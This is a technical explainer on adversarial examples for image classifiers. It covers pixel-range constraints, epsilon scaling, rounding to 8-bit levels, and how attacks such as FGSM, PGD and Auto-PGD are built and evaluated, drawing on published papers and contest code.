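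For a failed attack to be informative, the search itself has to stay within the valid pixel range, because correcting out-of-range values afterwards can miss valid adversarial examples. Suppose an image has one pixel with a clean value of 0.02, ε is 0.1, and the classifier mislabels the image when the pixel is below −0.05 or above 0.11. A search that ignores the range may follow the gradient downwards and stop at −0.08. An evaluator who then replaces −0.08 with 0 gets a correctly labelled image and records a failed attack. This overstates the classifier's robustness, since 0.12 is within both the valid range and the ε limit and gives a wrong label.

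Leaving the pixel range out does less harm in a proof. A certificate that covers the whole cube also covers the box of feasible images inside it, so it still holds, but it is harder to obtain. For the linear classifier above, with b = 2.8 and ε = 0.1, every feasible image gets the right label, but no certificate exists for the whole cube because it contains the misclassified point (−0.08, 1.08, 0.40).

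Allowing even a few images with pixels outside the valid range can change how attacks rank. *MNIST challenge* (2017) is a public contest in which Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack a network they had trained to be robust. Each entry consists of altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and the attack that leaves the network with the lowest accuracy ranks first. Among attacks with full access to the network, the best three entries reduced its accuracy to 88.00%, 88.04% and 88.06%. The first and second entries differ by four images, and the second and third by two, so an entrant with a similar score could take first place by counting a few out-of-range images.

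### Formulas that state the range and formulas that omit it

Szegedy and colleagues called their problem "box-constrained" because it included the pixel range. To make it solvable, they turned the requirement of a wrong label into a penalty that the search could trade against the size of the perturbation, but they kept the range as a strict limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016) also kept it strict when they designed stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They require 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel value x_i, where δ is the perturbation, so that the result is "still a valid image", and they compare three methods of enforcing this. Andriushchenko and colleagues go further by defining the classifier only for inputs in [0,1]^d.

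Other formulas leave it out. Mądry and colleagues write the fast gradient sign method as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

where ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A white pixel with a positive gradient goes straight to 1 + ε. Their stronger attack takes several smaller steps and returns after each one to the set S of allowed perturbations around the clean image, but the S they choose is the plain L-infinity ball, so this attack can also leave the range. Nothing in their framework requires that choice, since one could define S for each clean image to exclude any perturbation that takes a pixel value out of range. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, do this when they test 19 networks. They write the same multi-step attack with the same letter S, but define S by both the limit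 ε and the range [0,1]^d. Two papers can therefore print nearly identical formulas and allow different sets of points.

Recent work still omits the range from the definition. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation with a norm of at most ε produces a wrong label. Read literally, this includes perturbations that take an image outside the range. But they have already said that their inputs are images in [0,1]^D, where D is the number of pixel values. They also return to that range after every step when they generate images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To measure robust accuracy they use AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a search that stays within the range. The most sensible reading is that they treat the range as part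 of the definition of an input and didn't repeat it in the formula.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the valid pixel range out of its formulas. It defines an ordinary adversarial example using only the limit ε, and the clipping in its multi-step attack only returns each pixel to within ε of its original value. The paper then studies the reverse case, in which a picture changes so much that people can hardly recognise it but the network's label stays correct. These changes can be as large as 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is enough to push any pixel that starts below 80 or above 175 out of range. Those are 160 of the 256 possible values. The update formula for these images has no clipping, so taken literally it could move a pixel from 20 to −60. The code used in the experiments may well have prevented this.

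It is better to state the third condition explicitly, because the program that implements the classifier accepts any numbers, and someone who writes an attack from a formula without the range will get the wrong set. The condition is redundant if the classifier is defined only on [0,1]^d, and leaving it out gives shorter formulas and simpler results, such as the distance formula for linear classifiers.

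### What the contest rules and code enforce

Mądry and colleagues' omission of the pixel-range constraint appears to be shorthand. The rules of *MNIST challenge* allow each pixel to change by at most 0.3 and separately require each pixel to be in the range [0,1]. *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), the companion contest, sets ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and requires every pixel to stay within that range. In both contests, the organisers ran a script to check that each entry was valid before accepting its result.

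For CIFAR-10 that script is *run_attack.py*. It first finds the largest and smallest pixel values in the submission. If either is outside the valid range by more than 0.0001, it prints "Invalid pixel range" with the values it found and stops without running the network. Otherwise, it compares the submission with the clean test set and stops if any value has changed by more than ε plus the same 0.0001, a tolerance that allows for arithmetic rounding. It computes the network's accuracy only if both checks pass. The script rejects the whole submission if even one of its 10,000 × 3,072 = 30.72 million pixel values is invalid.

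The checks for MNIST are slightly stricter. A copy of that contest's script, *run attack*, also rejects entries containing "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. Any test of whether this value is greater or smaller than a number returns false. A CIFAR-10 entry made up entirely of these values would therefore pass both tests in *run_attack.py*, though it contains no images. A checker has to test directly that an entry consists of images.

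The scripts that generate attacks enforce the range too. In *pgd attack*, a copy of the CIFAR-10 script, each gradient step ends by clipping every pixel value to within ε of the original and then to between 0 and 255, with the comment "ensure valid pixel range". If the attack starts from a random point, the script also clips that point to the pixel range. The MNIST version, also called *pgd attack*, does the same with a range of 0 to 1. The published formula corresponds only to the first clipping operation, which keeps pixels within ε of the original.

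### The range as a setting in attack libraries

Most researchers use a library instead of writing their own attacks, and libraries handle the range differently. CleverHans, one of the earliest, leaves it to the user. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, write that users can configure the fast gradient sign method to keep its results in the expected input range. CleverHans's code for the multi-step attack takes the ends of the range as two settings, `clip_min` and `clip_max`, and passes them to every gradient step. AdverTorch uses the same names, and its gradient attacks set `clip_min` to 0 by default.

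Results are harder to compare when the pixel range is an optional setting. Papernot and colleagues built their library partly because a high accuracy under attack may mean only that someone implemented the attack badly. A low accuracy can also be misleading if the attack produced pixel values outside the valid range. They ask researchers to report the value of every setting, which would include the minimum and maximum pixel values. But their own example sentence gives only the library version, the attack, an ε of 0.3 and an accuracy of 97.9%, so a reader couldn't tell whether the attack had produced valid images.

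Other libraries leave less to the user. Torchattacks has no adjustable range in its version of the multi-step attack and requires input images to lie in [0,1]. In SecML-Torch's documentation, *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* includes lower and upper limits on pixel values in the attacker's problem, along with the limit on the norm, and explains that images must lie between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 255 to be valid samples.

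Foolbox, another library, attaches the range to the classifier instead of the attack. In one contest described on Ecosyste.ms, the organisers fixed the bounds at 0 and 255 for every entry, and Foolbox could divide the inputs by 255 for networks that took values from 0 to 1. This is the safest of these arrangements because every attack on a given classifier uses the same range without anyone having to set it each time. The bounds must still match the values the attack changes, which may differ from the stored pixel values if a program rescales the image before it reaches the network.

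## On what scale are epsilon and the pixel range stated?

An ε of 8 allows only a faint change if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but it allows every valid image if they run from 0 to 1. Researchers use both scales. For example, contests have set limits of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Dividing by 255 converts levels, the units of the 0-to-255 scale, to the [0,1] scale. A limit of 8 levels is 8/255, or about 0.031, and a limit of 0.3 is 76.5 levels. Many researchers write "8/255" instead of "0.031" because the fraction shows both the scale and the number of levels.

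An epsilon stated as a decimal can be ambiguous if the pixel scale is missing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, set the maximum perturbation to 0.3 for six attacks without giving a scale. If they meant 0.3 on a [0,255] scale, rounding each pixel value to the nearest whole number would have restored every clean image. Most of their attacks still worked after rounding, so they almost certainly meant a scale like [0,1].

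### Converting epsilon and converting the range

Networks rarely take stored pixel levels as input without converting them first. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found no standard conversion and listed three that popular ImageNet networks use. These appear below, after the plain [0,1] scale. In the formulas, i is the stored level and "mean" is the average over the training images.

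| Network input | Valid range | ε of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| i/255 | 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
| i/255 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.063 |
| i − mean | −mean to 255 − mean | 8 |

Each conversion multiplies the level by a constant and then adds or subtracts another. Since ε is a difference between two pixel values, the added constant cancels and only the multiplier affects ε, but both constants affect the ends of the valid range. An attacker who converts ε correctly for the second network but leaves the range at 0 to 1 rules out every pixel darker than mid-grey.

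Many ImageNet networks standardise their inputs, which means subtracting the average value of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. The usual figures for the red channel, on [0,1], are 0.485 and 0.229. With ε = 4/255, the conversions are

- ε: (4/255) / 0.229 ≈ 0.0685
- lower end of the range: (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ −2.12
- upper end of the range: (1 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 2.25

Green and blue have their own averages and deviations, so a single ε on the picture becomes a different number in each channel.

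If someone runs an attack on the standardised values without converting ε, a limit of 4/255 allows a red value to move by only 4 × 0.229 = 0.92 levels instead of four. The attack is much weaker than it would be with ε converted correctly, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

Clipping standardised values to [0,1] is also a bug. A standardised 0 corresponds to level 124 and a standardised 1 to level 182, so this clipping forces every red value into that band. The effect depends on which clip comes last. If the program clips to [0,1] last, a black pixel rises by 124 levels, and errors on a washed-out image far outside the ε limit are counted as successful attacks. If it clips to within ε last, the black pixel ends exactly four levels brighter, whether or not that helps the attack. The image is then feasible, but the attack can no longer choose how to change red values below about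 120 or above about 186, so it may miss errors.

Making standardisation the first step inside the model fixes this. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, with one ε and one range for every channel, and the same ε allows the same change to the picture for two networks that standardise differently. Back-propagation through the standardisation step divides each red gradient by 0.229, which doesn't change its sign. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, put the conversion inside the network so that they can describe every attack on the 0-to-255 scale.

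Recent papers can still be vague about this. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) applies ε to an image "already preprocessed and scaled accordingly", and its formula for the attack has no pixel range. One experiment uses ε = 4/255 on an ImageNet network. This is four levels if preprocessing means rescaling to [0,1], but only 0.92 levels in the red channel if it means the standardisation above. The denominator of 255 suggests rescaling to [0,1].

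### Why old values of epsilon are hard to compare

Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = .007 for the panda image. They explain that this is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, so each pixel value moved by one level. One level on [0,1] is only 0.0039, so GoogLeNet's inputs must span a wider range, about 0.007 × 255 = 1.8 units. On a range from −1 to 1, one level would be 0.0078, which fits if they truncated the number instead of rounding it. Anyone who assumes .007 is on [0,1] will think the pixel values moved by 1.8 levels, almost twice the real change.

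Their CIFAR-10 figure is harder to interpret. With ε = .1, the fast gradient sign method gave an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this ε to preprocessed images, whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the 87.15% shouldn't appear in the same column as results for the contest's 0.031, or 8/255. If the preprocessing only shifted and stretched the pixel values, and their original standard deviation on [0,1] was 0.25, then ε was about 0.05 on that scale, or 13 levels. Some kinds of preprocessing, such as whitening, also mix the values of different pixels. A cube of preprocessed values then doesn't correspond to a cube of pixel values, and no single number converts one ε into the other.

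### Do pixel values have to be whole numbers?

The condition that x′ lies in [0,1]^d allows values such as 100.4/255, which fall between the levels an 8-bit image file can store. Whether this matters depends partly on ε. If the clean image is 8-bit and ε is a whole number of levels, each pixel's allowed interval starts and ends on a whole level, so every corner of the feasible set is an image that an 8-bit file can store. Rounding any other feasible point to the nearest level keeps it feasible, because a number between two whole numbers can't round to anything outside them.

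If ε is not a whole number of 8-bit pixel levels, rounding can push a change past the limit. On the [0, 1] scale, an ε of 0.3 allows a pixel value to rise by up to 76.5 levels, which may round to 77. The largest whole-level change within the limit is 76, so for 8-bit images an ε of 0.3 is equivalent to 76/255.

Rounding can also undo the misclassification. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the true class when its score is positive. A clean image with 100 pixel values has a score of 30, and each value has a weight of 1 per level. Lowering every value by 0.4 levels brings the score to −10, so the image is misclassified, but rounding restores the clean image and its score of 30. Lowering every value by a whole level brings the score to −70, and this error survives in a saved file. With an ε of one level, an attacker who stops at 0.4 levels therefore misses an adversarial example that can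 be stored.

For any linear classifier, the lowest margin over the feasible set occurs at a corner. If ε is a whole number of levels, every corner has whole pixel values, so if any adversarial example exists, one with whole pixel values does too. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, which could label every storable image in the feasible set correctly and still misclassify a point between levels.

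### How often rounding undoes an attack

Carlini and Wagner search over decimal pixel values and then round each one to the nearest whole number, which they expected to degrade the result only slightly. When the degradation matters, they repair the rounded image with a greedy search over nearby images with whole-number pixel values.

Bu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings and measured how often each succeeded before and after rounding. For the ImageNet tests, they drew 100 images from 100 different classes, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. Rounding reduced the success rate of 14 of the 20 tools, and eight lost more than half of their successes. Four of the ImageNet results show how much the attacks differ:

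| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 10% |

In the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues start from a whole-number image and change each value by exactly one level per step, so every intermediate image can be stored without rounding. The other three attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just after the label changes, where a small disturbance can change it back. Bu and colleagues confirmed this by running the basic iterative method in Foolbox, which by default added a search for the closest point to the clean image that still fooled the network. Rounding then undid 90% of the method's successes.

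In a test of the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 MNIST images, rounding reduced the success rate from 98.61% to 98.58% at ε = 0.3. Rounding did not reduce the success rate at ε = 76/255, as expected from the arithmetic, because this limit is a whole number on the 0–255 scale.

Bu and colleagues ran targeted attacks wherever a tool offered them, so these percentages don't directly measure how much rounding harms untargeted attacks. Rounding probably spoils a targeted attack more easily, because the attack fails even if the label only moves from the chosen wrong class to another wrong class.

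Bonnet and colleagues studied untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. For each image, they looked for the smallest change that caused an error. Plain rounding ruined the attacks on ResNet-18 because most of the changes were well under a level. With the fast gradient sign method, rounding erases the whole perturbation if ε is below half a level and enlarges it to a full level if ε is between a half and one.

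They then used the gradient at the attacked point to choose whether to round each pixel value up or down to the next level, while trying to keep the total change small. This almost completely restored the attacks' success rates. Against ResNet-18, the fast gradient sign method did about ten percentage points better than without rounding, at a root-mean-square change of 0.4 levels. It could improve because the rounding step computes a fresh gradient, which corrects some of the original attack's choices. However, the change is larger under the L-infinity norm, where any storable image that differs from the clean one is at least a full level away.

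Rounding can undo even a large perturbation if the attack stops too early. Bonnet and colleagues show four attacks on the robust network, chosen for their visible distortion. In two of them, a street sign and a baseball, the root-mean-square changes were about 7 and 10 levels, yet plain rounding restored the correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. After rounding, projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, still succeeded in 98% to 99.6% of cases on three networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in 24%, 73% and 74% of cases, but in 89% to 94% when the digits after the decimal point were dropped instead. This is probably because dropping the digits turns even a tiny downward change into a full level. For example, a value that the attack lowers from 100 to 99.8 becomes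 99, while rounding to the nearest level returns it to 100. The PGD results are less informative than they look, because an ε of 0.3 on [0,1] is so large that rounding, which changes a value by at most half a level, hardly matters. At the more common limit of 8 levels, rounding could reduce the attack's success more.

Even much coarser rounding can leave an attack intact. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tries to protect large vision networks by reducing the number of pixel levels with dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 20 levels, the process was "effectively transparent" to the perturbation, although adjacent levels were about 13 times as far apart as in an 8-bit image. With three levels, the network correctly classified all six of the attacked images shown. Dithering preserves local averages better than plain rounding, so the two aren't interchangeable,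 but the 20-level result suggests that 8-bit storage is a weak defence against an attack that uses its full allowance.

### Should the definition require whole numbers?

Bonnet and colleagues think that attacks should produce real digital images. They reviewed 25 papers from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that 88% proposed attacks that did not produce such images. They also dispute the threat model of a 2017 competition that let attackers choose any decimal inputs. Its organisers had argued that a real attacker might upload a file designed to make a program read it incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues reply that this is an attack on the software that loads the file, and that an attacker who could inject arbitrary decimals would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1. They add that a simple check for unrounded values would block most published attacks.

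Their argument is convincing for a service that accepts only 8-bit files, but 256 levels is a convention of the file format. Zhu and colleagues note that PNG files can also store 16 bits per value and that TIFF files can store decimals. 16-bit levels are 257 times finer than 8-bit levels, so a change of 0.4 of an 8-bit level would survive almost exactly if the service keeps the extra precision.

The continuous range is still the better choice for a certificate, because the certificate then also covers every storable image, whatever the file format. But when a program that tries to prove robustness returns a counterexample instead, that image may no longer be adversarial after its pixels are rounded to whole-number levels. Bu and colleagues tested one such program, MIPVerify, on 100 MNIST images. It produced counterexamples for 42% of them, and none remained adversarial after rounding. The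 researchers recommend measuring an attack's success only on images with whole-number pixel values. If ε is a whole number of levels, an evaluator can do this by rounding each result and running the classifier on it again.

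## How is such an image found?

Most attackers search for an adversarial example by using the gradient of the loss to choose which way to move each pixel value. They can't try every feasible image because there are too many. With ε = 8 levels, most pixel values can take 17 whole-number levels, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values has up to about 10^3,780 feasible images around it.

### One step to a corner

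The fast gradient sign method comes from treating the loss as if it were linear in the pixels. Write g_i for the gradient's entry for pixel value i. Close to the clean image,

L(x′) ≈ L(x) + g_1(x′_1 − x_1) + … + g_d(x′_d − x_d)

Suppose this were exact throughout the feasible set. Each term contains only one pixel value, and each pixel value has its own feasible interval, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time:

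- if g_i is positive, the best value is the upper end, min(1, x_i + ε)
- if g_i is negative, the best value is the lower end, max(0, x_i − ε)
- if g_i is zero, every value is equally good, and the pixel can stay where it is

Moving each value by a full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign and then clipping to the valid range gives the same point:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(g), 0, 1)

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with three pixel values, the full step takes (0.02, 0.98, 0.50) to (−0.08, 1.08, 0.40). Clipping then gives (0, 1, 0.40), which is the feasible image with the lowest score.

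If no pixel value reaches the end of the range, the step raises the linear approximation by ε × (|g_1| + … + |g_d|), so the tiny changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues call this effect "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights even when the image contains much stronger ones. This increase grows in proportion to the number of pixel values d only if the average size of the weights stays about the same as images get larger. If that average shrank in proportion to 1/√d, the increase would grow only with √d, and if it shrank in proportion to 1/d, the increase wouldn't grow at all.

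For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds exactly the allowed image with the highest loss. This works because the cross-entropy loss, though curved, rises whenever the true class's lead in score falls, and that lead is linear in the pixels. With three or more classes, the method isn't guaranteed to find the worst image, because one perturbation usually can't reduce the true class's lead over every other class as much as possible at once.

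On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one step made a single-layer classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. The deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of this kind on a mixture of clean and attacked images, which cut its error rate on attacked images to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped. The error rate on attacked images was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by exactly ε up or down, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε.

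These results are from 2014, and the 17.9% measures resistance only to an attacker who takes a single step.

### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss near the point where the attacker computed it, and the corner that the one-step method jumps to can be too far away for that description to hold. In the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues take small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. With X for the clean image and α for the step size, the update is

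X′ ← Clip(X′ + α · sign(∇L(X′, y)))

On the 0-to-255 scale, a single formula applies both limits to each pixel value:

Clip(X′) = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

The inner maximum raises a value that is too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that is too high. They used steps of one level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) of them, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Moving a pixel value from its clean value to its limit takes ε steps, so a few are left for corrections.

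For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.05 and 0.60, with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. The feasible intervals are 0 to 0.15 and 0.50 to 0.70. Suppose also that the gradient is negative for the first value and positive for the second at every step.

| Step | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.01, 0.64) | (0.01, 0.64) |
| 2 | (−0.03, 0.68) | (0, 0.68) |
| 3 | (−0.04, 0.72) | (0, 0.70) |

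The first value stops at the end of the valid range and the second at the ε limit. Because the signs never change, the search ends at the same corner that the fast gradient sign method would have reached in one step. The extra steps are useful only if a sign changes during the search. If the first sign turned positive at step 4, the pixel would rise from 0 to 0.04 in that step. If the attacker clipped only at the end, the pixel would have fallen to −0.07 before step 4 and would need two steps to return to the valid range.

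Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. The one-step method roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried, 2 levels. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε = 32 and fell to almost zero only at 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. For ε below 48, the iterative method lowered accuracy more than the one-step method and left the pictures more intact.

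### Clipping gives the nearest feasible point

After every step, projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the image to the nearest feasible point, an operation called projection. Clipping computes the projection exactly for this feasible set, though finding the nearest point can be hard for other sets.

Let v be the point that the attacker has stepped to. The nearest feasible point u minimises the squared distance

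(u_1 − v_1)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²

with each u_i between l_i = max(0, x_i − ε) and h_i = min(1, x_i + ε). No term shares a variable with another, so the attacker can minimise each separately. The nearest number to v_i in an interval is v_i itself if it lies inside and the closer end if it doesn't, which is what clipping returns.

Many programs clip twice instead, once to the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε and once to the interval from 0 to 1. The result is the same in either order:

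- If v_i lies between l_i and h_i, it is inside both intervals and neither clip changes it.
- If v_i is above h_i, it is also above both lower limits, because both intervals contain x_i and h_i is therefore at least as large as either lower limit. Clipping can only bring v_i down, and never below h_i. After both clips, the value is the smallest of v_i, x_i + ε and 1, which is h_i.
- If v_i is below l_i, the same argument upside down gives l_i.

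The proof requires the intervals to overlap, which they always do when the clean image is valid. In the earlier case, where standardised values were clipped to [0,1], the order mattered because a black pixel's two intervals did not overlap.

### Starting from random points

Mądry and colleagues use the same kind of update but begin at a random point in the epsilon ball. They move every pixel by the same α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, whereas textbook PGD would move each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The equal-sized step is the best one for a linear loss when no value may change by more than α. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* that this is technically steepest descent under the L-infinity norm and not standard PGD, but it is still called PGD.

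A random start can find an error that a search from the clean image always misses. In the one-pixel classifier from earlier, darkening the clean value of 0.5 to 0.4 produces an error, while brightening it to 0.6 produces a higher loss but a correct label. The gradient at 0.5 points towards 0.6, so a search that starts from the clean image never finds the error. But the gradient changes sign at about 0.463, and any search that starts below that ends at 0.4. A start chosen uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 has a 31% chance of being below that point, so ten starts have about a 98% chance of finding the error. The attacker has to check the label at the end of every run, because keeping only the run with the highest loss would discard the error.

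On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 levels and steps of 2 levels, Mądry and colleagues trained copies of one large network in three ways and attacked each copy. The entries give the percentage of test images that the network still labelled correctly.

| Training images | Clean | One step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Altered by one step | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
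| Altered by PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network in the middle row was trained against a one-step attack at this ε. It classified one-step attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but an attack using seven smaller steps made it misclassify every image. One-step attacks produce a very restricted set of perturbations, and the network had learned to handle little beyond that set.

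On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the accuracy of the network trained against PGD was 93.2% under 40 steps from one random start, 91.8% under 100 steps from one start, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts. The step size was 0.01, so 40 steps can move a mid-grey pixel by at most 0.4, but its allowed interval is 0.6 long. A search that starts near the wrong end of many intervals therefore can't reach the right corner in 40 steps, which may partly explain why 100 steps lowered the accuracy further.

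Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and lay in directions nearly at right angles to one another. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD.

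They also acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, a possibility that is easy to underestimate in high dimensions. If the starting points that lead to such points fill less than about 3 parts in 100,000 of the ball, then 100,000 random starts have at least a 5% chance of missing all of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, even a box that spans 99% of every side of the ball fills only about 4 parts in 10^14 of its volume. The experiment also measured only the loss, and a tight cluster of losses doesn't show whether some point with an ordinary loss is misclassified. The MNIST accuracies above give another reason for caution, since going from one start to 20 found adversarial examples for another 2.5% of the test images.

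### Letting the search choose its own step size

With a fixed step size, large steps cover the feasible set quickly but overshoot, while small steps can settle on a mediocre point close to the start. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

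The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its interval to the other. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, and a projection keeps the result feasible. At scheduled checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best objective value hasn't improved since

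After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints after the start fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps get shorter because the search explores in a long early phase and refines in the later ones. The user chooses only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six did on 32 networks. Average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin made a larger difference, lowering the averages to 49.46% and 50.42% respectively.

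One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient can vanish. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its labels, but the probability of the true class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixels don't change. To prevent this, Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the objective. With this objective, Auto-PGD's average was 48.53%.

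Their tests are also relevant to the conjecture about gradient-based attacks. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes. The loss in fixed-step runs tended to level off too low, so a plateau is weak evidence that a search has found the highest loss it can.

### Stopping when the search goes in circles

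PGD with a fixed step size can also waste most of its steps. In the two-pixel example, the first value is held at 0. If the gradient for the second pixel is positive when its value is below 0.65 and negative when it is above, a search that reaches (0, 0.64) will alternate between that point and (0, 0.68) indefinitely.

Doldo and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule in 2025. In PGD without momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so a search that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same sequence forever. None of the points in that sequence is misclassified, because the search would have stopped there. The attacker can therefore give up on the image, since continuing would not find an adversarial example. To save memory, their program stores a short numerical code for each perturbation and compares the codes. The argument works with any fixed rule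 for returning to the feasible set, including one that enforces the valid pixel range.

They tested the rule on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to withstand attacks, with up to 1,000 steps per image and a step size of ε/4. The measured accuracy was identical with and without the rule on every network. The saving in steps ranged from 1.7% to 96%:

| Dataset | ε | Networks | Reduction in steps |
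|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 5 | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3 | 46%, 95%, 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 4 | 1.7%, 1.7%, 96%, 96% |

Running times fell by similar amounts, except on the two CIFAR-100 networks that hardly ever produced cycles, where checking for cycles made the attack up to 2% slower.

Nearly all of the saving comes from images on which the attack fails. Successful attacks typically took two or three steps, and only the failures used the full 1,000. With the rule, the average failure on one ImageNet network took 91 steps. Doldo and colleagues also note that the standard PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox don't check for success as they run, so they run the full number of steps even when the attack succeeds at once.

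Stopping a search early leaves time for another random start. The same work reports that PGD with cycle detection, even without extra starts, reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five of seven CIFAR networks, and by 7 to 11 percentage points more on four of them. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Croce and Hein, where PGD and Auto-PGD were usually within about a point of each other and Auto-PGD did better. The two comparisons used different networks, but gaps this large may come from the software's settings rather than the methods. This discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that accuracies were identical with and without cycle detection.

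### Other ways to stay inside the limits

Clipping after each step is simple, but it can interfere with more elaborate optimisers. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 while searching for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label.

*Clipping after each step* can work badly with momentum. Momentum carries part of the last step into the next one, so the optimiser can keep moving in a direction that the clip has just cancelled.

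*Clipping inside the objective* lets the variables take any value and clips them only when computing the classifier's scores. This avoids sudden changes during optimisation, but once a value has gone far past 1, small changes to it have no effect on the scores, so its gradient is zero and nothing moves it back into range.

*Changing the variable* removes the constraint. The optimiser works with an unrestricted number w_i and sets

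x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1.

On MNIST, with Carlini and Wagner's best objective and randomly chosen target labels, all three ways of keeping pixels in the valid range succeeded every time. The average L2 change was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with the tanh formula and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The choice of objective mattered more, with a factor of about three between the best and the worst of the seven they tried.

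The tanh formula covers only the valid range, but an attacker can build ε into it as well. Using the ends l_i and h_i of each pixel's feasible interval, set

x′_i = (l_i + h_i)/2 + (h_i − l_i)/2 × tanh(w_i)

For the image (0.05, 0.60) with ε = 0.1, this gives 0.075 + 0.075 tanh(w_1) and 0.60 + 0.10 tanh(w_2). Every choice of w_1 and w_2 is feasible. But strong L-infinity perturbations tend to lie at the corners of the feasible region, which this formula approaches only as each w_i goes to plus or minus infinity. When a value has gone 99% of the way from the middle of its interval to the end, the slope is only 2% of its value at the middle, so a search that uses the size of the gradient becomes very slow. A pure black or pure white pixel is at an end of its interval, so the search can't start exactly from a clean image that contains one unless the interval is widened slightly.

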